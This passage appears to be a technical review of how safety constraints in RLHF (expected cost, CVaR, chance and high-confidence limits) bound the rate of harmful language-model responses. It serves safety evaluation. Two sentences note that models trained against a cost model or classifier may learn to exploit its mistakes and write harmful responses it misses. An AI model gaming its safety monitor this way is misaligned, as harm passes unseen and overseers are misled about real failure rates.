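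Assuming a normal distribution therefore understated the risk by up to six orders of magnitude. At the median distances above, Cantelli's inequality gives upper bounds of 2.6% and 3.8%. These are too high to certify the policies, but they hold for any distribution with that mean and variance.

In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) instead assume that costs beyond VaR follow a generalized Pareto distribution, a family that includes exponential and heavier tails. Their method trains under a CVaR limit, and they prove under this assumption that when CVaR is within the limit, the violation probability is at most ε/e, or about 0.018 at ε = 0.05. Without any assumption about the tail, CVaR guarantees only 0.05. The theorem has 1 − ε in place of ε because it uses ε for the confidence level, although the paper elsewhere uses ε for the size of the tail. Entering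 0.05 in the formula as printed therefore gives a much weaker bound of 0.35.

Their experiments report mean episode costs, not violation rates, so readers cannot use them to check this bound. They used ε = 0.5, at which a CVaR limit alone guarantees only that at most half of episodes break the limit. For a one-legged hopping robot, the mean cost was 12.53 against a limit of 25, from which Markov's inequality gives almost the same guarantee. They evaluated policies with 30 episodes, and even if none had broken the limit, the binomial bound would support only the claim that the violation probability is at most 0.095.

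## Reading expected-cost limits in the training of language models

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give responses with a high predicted reward. An episode here is one response to one prompt. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added an expected-cost limit to this procedure, and several later methods build on it.

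### A harm cost that can be negative

Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two responses was more harmful and whether each was harmful at all. They trained a cost model on both kinds of answer to push the cost C above 0 for harmful responses and below 0 for harmless ones, so about half of the scale is negative.

"Safe RLHF" first requires the cost C to be at most 0 for every response to every prompt. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, the paper instead limits the average cost over prompts and responses. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. The paper describes this limit as a way to control the probability of harmful responses.

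The limit alone does not bound that probability, because Markov's inequality requires a cost that is never negative. Suppose that 99% of responses cost 0.01 and 1% cost −1. The mean is 0.0099 − 0.01 = −0.0001, which meets a threshold of 0 even though 99% of responses are on the harmful side of the boundary.

A threshold below 0 helps only if the cost has a floor. If no response costs less than −M, then C + M is never negative, and Markov's inequality gives

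P(C ≥ 0) ≤ 1 + E[C]/M.

If the cost of a response is never below −20 and the mean cost is −3, at most 85% of responses can be harmful. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes a floor on the cost, but when the mean cost is 0, the bound is 100% for any floor.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for harmless responses offsetting harmful ones in the mean cost. It reports mean costs and unsafe rates for two small language models.

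| Model | Training | Mean cost | Responses with C > 0 | Unsafe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Starting model | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Starting model | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

RePO is the paper's own method. With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's mean cost is well below 0, but almost a quarter of its responses are over the boundary. The last two columns are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 judged responses to a largely different set of prompts. The cost model that produced the fourth column was also used to train the RePO models, which may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

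Safe RLHF can still reduce harm considerably. In the original experiments, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training that included new prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. The 2.45% was measured on one set of prompts and could not have been derived from the threshold of −3.

### Three ways to repair the limit

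A designer can limit the mean of the positive part C+ (C for harmful responses and 0 for the rest), the mean of an indicator cost, or CVaR. The table shows each limit applied to the example in which 99% of responses have a cost of 0.01, with ε = 0.05.

| Limited quantity | Value in the example | What the limit guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| E[C] ≤ 0 | −0.0001 | Nothing about the share of harmful responses |
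| E[C+] ≤ b | 0.0099 | At most a share b/c of responses cost c or more, for any c > 0 |
| P(C > 0) ≤ ε | 0.99 | At most a share ε are harmful |
| CVaR ≤ 0 | 0.01 | At most a share ε are harmful |

Taking the positive part of the cost stops harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones, but slightly harmful responses still add very little to the expected cost. The example meets a limit of b = 0.01. The constraint limits the share of harmful responses only when b = 0, and then it allows none. One solution is to start counting cost at a margin below the boundary, which leads back to the buffered probability and the CVaR limit.

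The indicator cost gives the most direct guarantee but, unlike CVaR, ignores how severe the harm is. All of these guarantees apply to harm as the cost model or classifier defines it.

### Limits on the average and limits for each prompt

Suppose that dangerous requests make up 1% of prompts, and that the model answers half of them harmfully but never responds harmfully otherwise, so its average rate of harmful responses is 0.5%. If dangerous requests rise to 10% of prompts, the rate rises to 5%, although the model has not changed. A 0.5% limit on each prompt would keep the average within 0.5% for any mixture of the same prompts. This limit is much harder to check, since showing at 95% confidence that each prompt meets it takes 598 responses to that prompt, none of them harmful.

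Where a method takes the positive part determines which costs can cancel out. For example, suppose two prompts are equally common and each has two equally likely responses, with costs of −10 and 2 for the first prompt and −1 and 5 for the second.

- The overall mean is −1, so its positive part is 0.
- The prompts have means of −4 and 2. Taking the positive part of each and then averaging gives 1.
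- Taking the positive part of each response and then averaging gives 1.75.

RePO uses the last of these. Peng and colleagues prove that it enforces C ≤ 0 for every response if the weight on harm can grow without limit. In practice they cap the weight, and some responses remained over the boundary (3.9% and 8.5% in the table).

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) subtract a threshold d from the overall average cost and take the positive part of the result. They acknowledge that this enforces safety in expectation, not for each response. Their cost comes from a classifier and lies between 0 and 1, so Markov's inequality applies again. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as harmful, a mean cost of at most d guarantees that the share of harmful responses is at most 2d.

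Their theorem bounds how far the mean can exceed d if the penalty weight is at least R/ε, where R is the largest absolute reward and ε here is the permitted excess. If rewards can have either sign, breaking the limit can raise the reward by up to 2R, so the weight has to be twice as large. Their experiments use a moderate fixed weight without knowing R, so the theorem does not guarantee that the trained model meets the bound. Human evaluators preferred the model's responses in about 60% of comparisons, but a preference rate does not measure how often responses are harmful.

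CVaR can also apply to each prompt separately. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that does this by improving the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. If every prompt has a CVaR of at most 0, every prompt meets the chance constraint. A limit on the average of these CVaRs is weaker, because a very safe prompt can offset an unsafe one.

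### High-confidence and tail limits in recent work

A high-confidence limit accounts for the error in estimating a mean from a finite sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, a method that trains a model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the mean cost and then tests it on held-out prompts. HC-RLHF returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the mean cost is within the threshold. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

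HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose mean cost is too high is at most δ. The guarantee assumes that the average cost in the test is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The method still limits the expected cost, now with a stated confidence, although *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as replacing the expectation constraint. A model whose responses cost −10 and 5 equally often would almost always pass such a test with 1,000 prompts and a threshold of 0, even though half of its responses are harmful.

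HC-RLHF also trains its cost model only on comparisons between responses. The training loss depends only on the difference between two costs for the same prompt, so adding a constant to both doesn't change the loss. Without the yes-or-no labels that Dai and colleagues used, there is no reason for a cost of 0 to be the boundary between harmless and harmful responses.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose mean cost was above 0. If the trials were independent, the binomial upper bound on the failure probability would be 9.5%, just below δ, but the training sets were resampled from the same data. Across three language models, the cost model rated 97% to 99% of responses as safe.

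Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole cost distribution with that of a reference model. Their ideal is stochastic dominance, which means that the new model exceeds any given cost level no more often than the reference does. In their experiment the reference gave unsafe responses 45% of the time, so even dominance would guarantee only that the new model's rate is at most 45%. They train with a weaker constraint, called RAD, which requires a minimum total improvement over the parts of the distribution where the new model is better but does not limit how much worse it can be elsewhere.

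Qwen2.5-3B was trained in several versions on BeaverTails, a public dataset of harm judgements. The version that weights costs like CVaR gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, according to the cost model used in training. Its mean cost was higher, so comparing means would have favoured Safe RLHF, even though Safe RLHF gave more unsafe responses.

On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the CVaR version's advantage was small. GPT-4o-mini judged its response less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. These shares varied by 7 to 8 percentage points between training runs.

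A tail limit can also apply to a filter on the model's output. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) generates 40 responses per prompt with LLaMA 2 7B and calibrates a cut-off on a machine toxicity score to control the CVaR or VaR of human toxicity scores. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts such a cut-off as the responses change over time. Both experiments use another scoring model in place of human raters, so the results do not show how well the methods control toxicity as people judge it. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies chance constraints to fine-tuning.

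### From the flagged rate to the true rate

A harm classifier makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity s is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity q is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If a share p of responses is harmful, the flagged rate is

f = s·p + (1 − q)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

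p = (f + q − 1)/(s + q − 1).

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a formula to estimate the true rate of similar review comments from the rate flagged by a classifier. The classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If a harm classifier had the same error rates and flagged 5% of responses, the estimated true rate would be 2.2%. At any flagged rate below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative number, which the paper replaces with zero, so an estimate of zero does not show that there are no failures.

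The estimate is very sensitive to the specificity when harm is rare. With 94 negative cases, the true specificity could plausibly be 0.95 or 0.99, which would give estimates of 0 or 4.6% for the same flagged rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when s + q − 1 is small, which happens when the classifier is little better than chance.

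An upper bound on the true rate p requires only the sensitivity s. Since the flagged rate f is at least s·p, the true rate is at most f/s, or 5.7% in the example. A designer who wants a true rate of at most ε can limit the flagged rate to sε. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated judge detected only about a fifth of known failure patterns in a study of customer transaction agents. If the judge also missed four out of five individual failures, a flagged rate of 1% could mean a true rate of 5%. The paper argues that even a flagged rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human judgements.

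These conversions assume that the error rates stay the same, but training can change them. A model trained to avoid flags may learn to write harmful responses that the classifier misses, so people should label responses from the finished model. A classifier can also flag harmless responses. Pandit and colleagues show that Safe RLHF's cost model rated a harmless reply about lock-picking as unsafe, and they attribute such errors partly to sensitivity to keywords.

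### From one conversation to a deployment

If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a failure, a million conversations contain 100 failures on average, even if failures cluster. If conversations fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 conversations is 63%. For a million conversations to contain fewer than one failure on average, the failure rate must be below one in a million. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about three million test conversations without a failure.

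A failure rate also depends on whether it is counted per response or per conversation. Safe RLHF applies its cost limit to single responses, but a conversation may contain 20. By the union bound, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per response allows failures in up to 1 in 500 such conversations.

Test prompts also differ from the prompts users ordinarily send. The 2.45% rate of harmful responses that Dai and colleagues measured would mean 24,500 harmful responses per million only if all prompts were like those in the test. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were like them, the expected number would be about 25 per million, plus any harmful responses to ordinary prompts.

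In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study failures too rare to appear in a small test. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given harmful behaviour, and find that the highest probability observed grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts cover up to 1,000 times more queries than they tested. The highest probability matters even when the average is low, because a user who finds a query that nearly always produces harm can send it again.
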